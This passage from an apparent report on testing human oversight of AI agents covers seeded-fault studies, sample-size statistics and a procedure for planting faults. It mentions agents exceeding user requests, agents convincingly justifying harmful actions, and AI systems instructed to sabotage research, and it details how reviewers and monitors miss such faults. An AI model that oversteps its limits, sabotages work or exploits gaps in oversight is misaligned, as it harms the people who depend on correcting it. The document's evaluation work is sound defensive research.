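The Halden alarm experiment used six crews and the staffing experiment used eight. Experiments this small can miss real improvements. To estimate how often, suppose every crew tries both an old display and a new one. The effect size is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the improvement varies between crews. The table gives the chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 0.05 level.

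| Crews | Moderate effect (0.5) | Large effect (1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 8 | 23% | 68% |
| 34 | 81% | Over 99% |

With eight crews, researchers would miss a moderate effect about three times in four. A null result is therefore hardly any evidence against a moderate effect. It is only modest evidence against a large one. Giving each crew more scenarios makes that crew's score more reliable, but it doesn't show how other crews would perform.

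A perfect result is also less reassuring than it looks. If eight out of eight crews pass a scenario, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate among all crews is below about 31 percent. At that rate, eight crews chosen at random would still all pass about one time in 20. This is why nuclear validation depends heavily on hard scenarios, expert observers and earlier tests. A company that reviews flags every day has an advantage because it can test the same people hundreds of times.

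### Published tests of people overseeing AI agents

A seeded test puts a known fault in the work stream to see whether overseers catch it. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual, and few researchers have seeded faults in the work of AI agents. Overseers have mostly done poorly in the seeded tests run so far.

| Test | Seeded fault | Share caught |
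| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | A dangerous command in a permission prompt | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers | Code that passed the visible checks but was wrong | 28% in the first round, 51% in the second |
| Yan, 113 people without software backgrounds | Seven actions that went beyond the user's request | About 60% when people approved every action, 40% when they set rules first |

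The last row comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with percentages calculated from the differences and counts reported there. People who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask me", then approved the excessive actions when asked. Some may have been happy with the extra actions, so not every approval was necessarily a lapse of attention.

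The programming study shows where oversight broke down. Participants had 71 chances to fix a hidden fault. In 65 of them they did some checking beyond the required tests, so an evaluation that recorded only whether people checked would have made them look diligent. But in only 40 did they examine a risk relevant to the task. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in five of those they failed to recognize what it meant. They fixed 28 faults, including two they found in other ways.

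Asking people how sure they were wouldn't have helped either. In 79 percent of the cases where they left a fault in place, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign, since they took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. But people may also take longer because they have found a fault and are repairing it, so requiring a minimum reading time would not necessarily help them catch more faults.

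In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for checking an agent that uses a web browser. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so a real gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The extra confidence is a reason to test any new display with seeded faults, even if reviewers like it.

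### A procedure for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before deployment cannot cover everything an agent might do, so the tests have to continue during use. A company could proceed like this:

1. Take each failure on its list that a person is supposed to catch, and write several scenarios for it. Give each one a first sign and a deadline. In some, the agent should explain a harmful action convincingly. Add harmless cases that look suspicious.
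2. Set the pass criteria, including how many misses to allow. A catch after the deadline counts as a miss.
3. Run the scenarios with the usual team, screens and AI monitor, using copies of real systems.
4. Once the agents are live, insert seeds at random times, including nights and busy periods.
5. For each seed, record whether the monitor flagged it, whether a reviewer caught it, and how long each took. Count false reports too.
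6. Repeat the tests after every change of model, monitor or staff.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) suggests a similar test for approvals. Evaluators would plant proposals that are prohibited or unclear in scope, then measure the reviewers' correct rejections, decision time and workload.

A seed put into the agent's recorded actions tests both the monitor and the reviewers, while one put straight into the review queue tests only the reviewers. Suppose the company seeds 60 harmful actions into the agent's record, the monitor flags 48, and reviewers catch 45 of those. The reviewers caught 94 percent of what they saw, but the whole arrangement caught only 75 percent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) also recommends testing people and AI together, because the most dangerous errors occur when people defer to an AI system that is wrong.

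*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage research and the organization measures how often its oversight detects the sabotage. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate because it requires an isolated copy of the real working environment.

### How many seeds to use

If overseers miss a share m of harmful cases, the chance that they catch all of n independent seeds is:

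(1 − m)ⁿ

A team that misses 5 percent of seeds has a 4.8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching all 59. So if a team catches all 59, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the team's miss rate is below 5 percent. If the team misses any, the company needs more seeds to reach the same conclusion.

| Misses | Seeds to show a miss rate below 10% | Seeds to show a miss rate below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
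| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The company has to choose its row before it starts. If it keeps adding seeds until the result looks good enough, the 95 percent no longer holds.

Good teams often fail the shortest test, which requires catching all 59 seeds. A team that misses only 2 percent of harmful cases would pass it 30 percent of the time, but would pass the test with 124 seeds and two permitted misses 55 percent of the time. Exposing a bad team takes far fewer seeds. A team that misses half of all harmful cases has a 3 percent chance of catching five in a row, so it makes sense to start with a small test.

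Running 59 seeds at three a day takes about four working weeks. A company that changes its model every month would barely finish one round before the next change, so it should also run a shorter set of its hardest scenarios before each change goes live.

The calculation assumes that the seeds are independent and resemble real cases. In the programming study, the share of people who fixed a fault ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, so a company could get almost any result by choosing which seeds to use. The company should report results separately for each kind of failure, although 59 seeds spread over ten kinds would leave only about six for each.

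### How seeded tests go wrong

Reviewers can recognize a planted test case, or seed, if it involves a fake customer called "Test User" or belongs to a run of harmful actions that appears every Monday morning. Invented seeds can also differ from the mistakes that agents make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify. The best seeds therefore come from a company's own record of agent mistakes, with the names, dates and files altered. Someone who doesn't review flags can then try to pick them out from a mixture of seeded and real cases. If they do much better than chance, the seeds need to be more realistic.

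People also behave differently when they expect a test. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first results, one suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly. The rise from 28 to 51 percent probably reflects some of this suspicion as well as practice. The extra care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is only a hint, but it suggests spacing seeded faults irregularly, because a reviewer who has just caught one may be unusually alert for the next.

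It is better to tell reviewers that there are planted test cases, but not when to expect them, than to keep the whole programme secret, because reviewers who discovered it would have reason to distrust their managers. The share of planted cases they catch then shows how the team performs when it knows a test is possible. If the planting never stops, the team will work the same way on ordinary days. Managers shouldn't reward catches alone, or reviewers will report everything.

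The worst outcome is a seed that causes the harm it was meant to imitate. For example, a company could release a program to customers with a seeded fault that nobody caught. A seeded payment should therefore have no working account behind it, and a seeded deletion should act on a copy. Faulty code should go into a branch that the release system refuses to publish. One person outside the review team needs a complete list of active seeds with an expiry time for each, and software should remove any seed that expires. That person must also remove seeds from the records used to train monitors or set permissions, since reviewers will have wrongly approved some of them.
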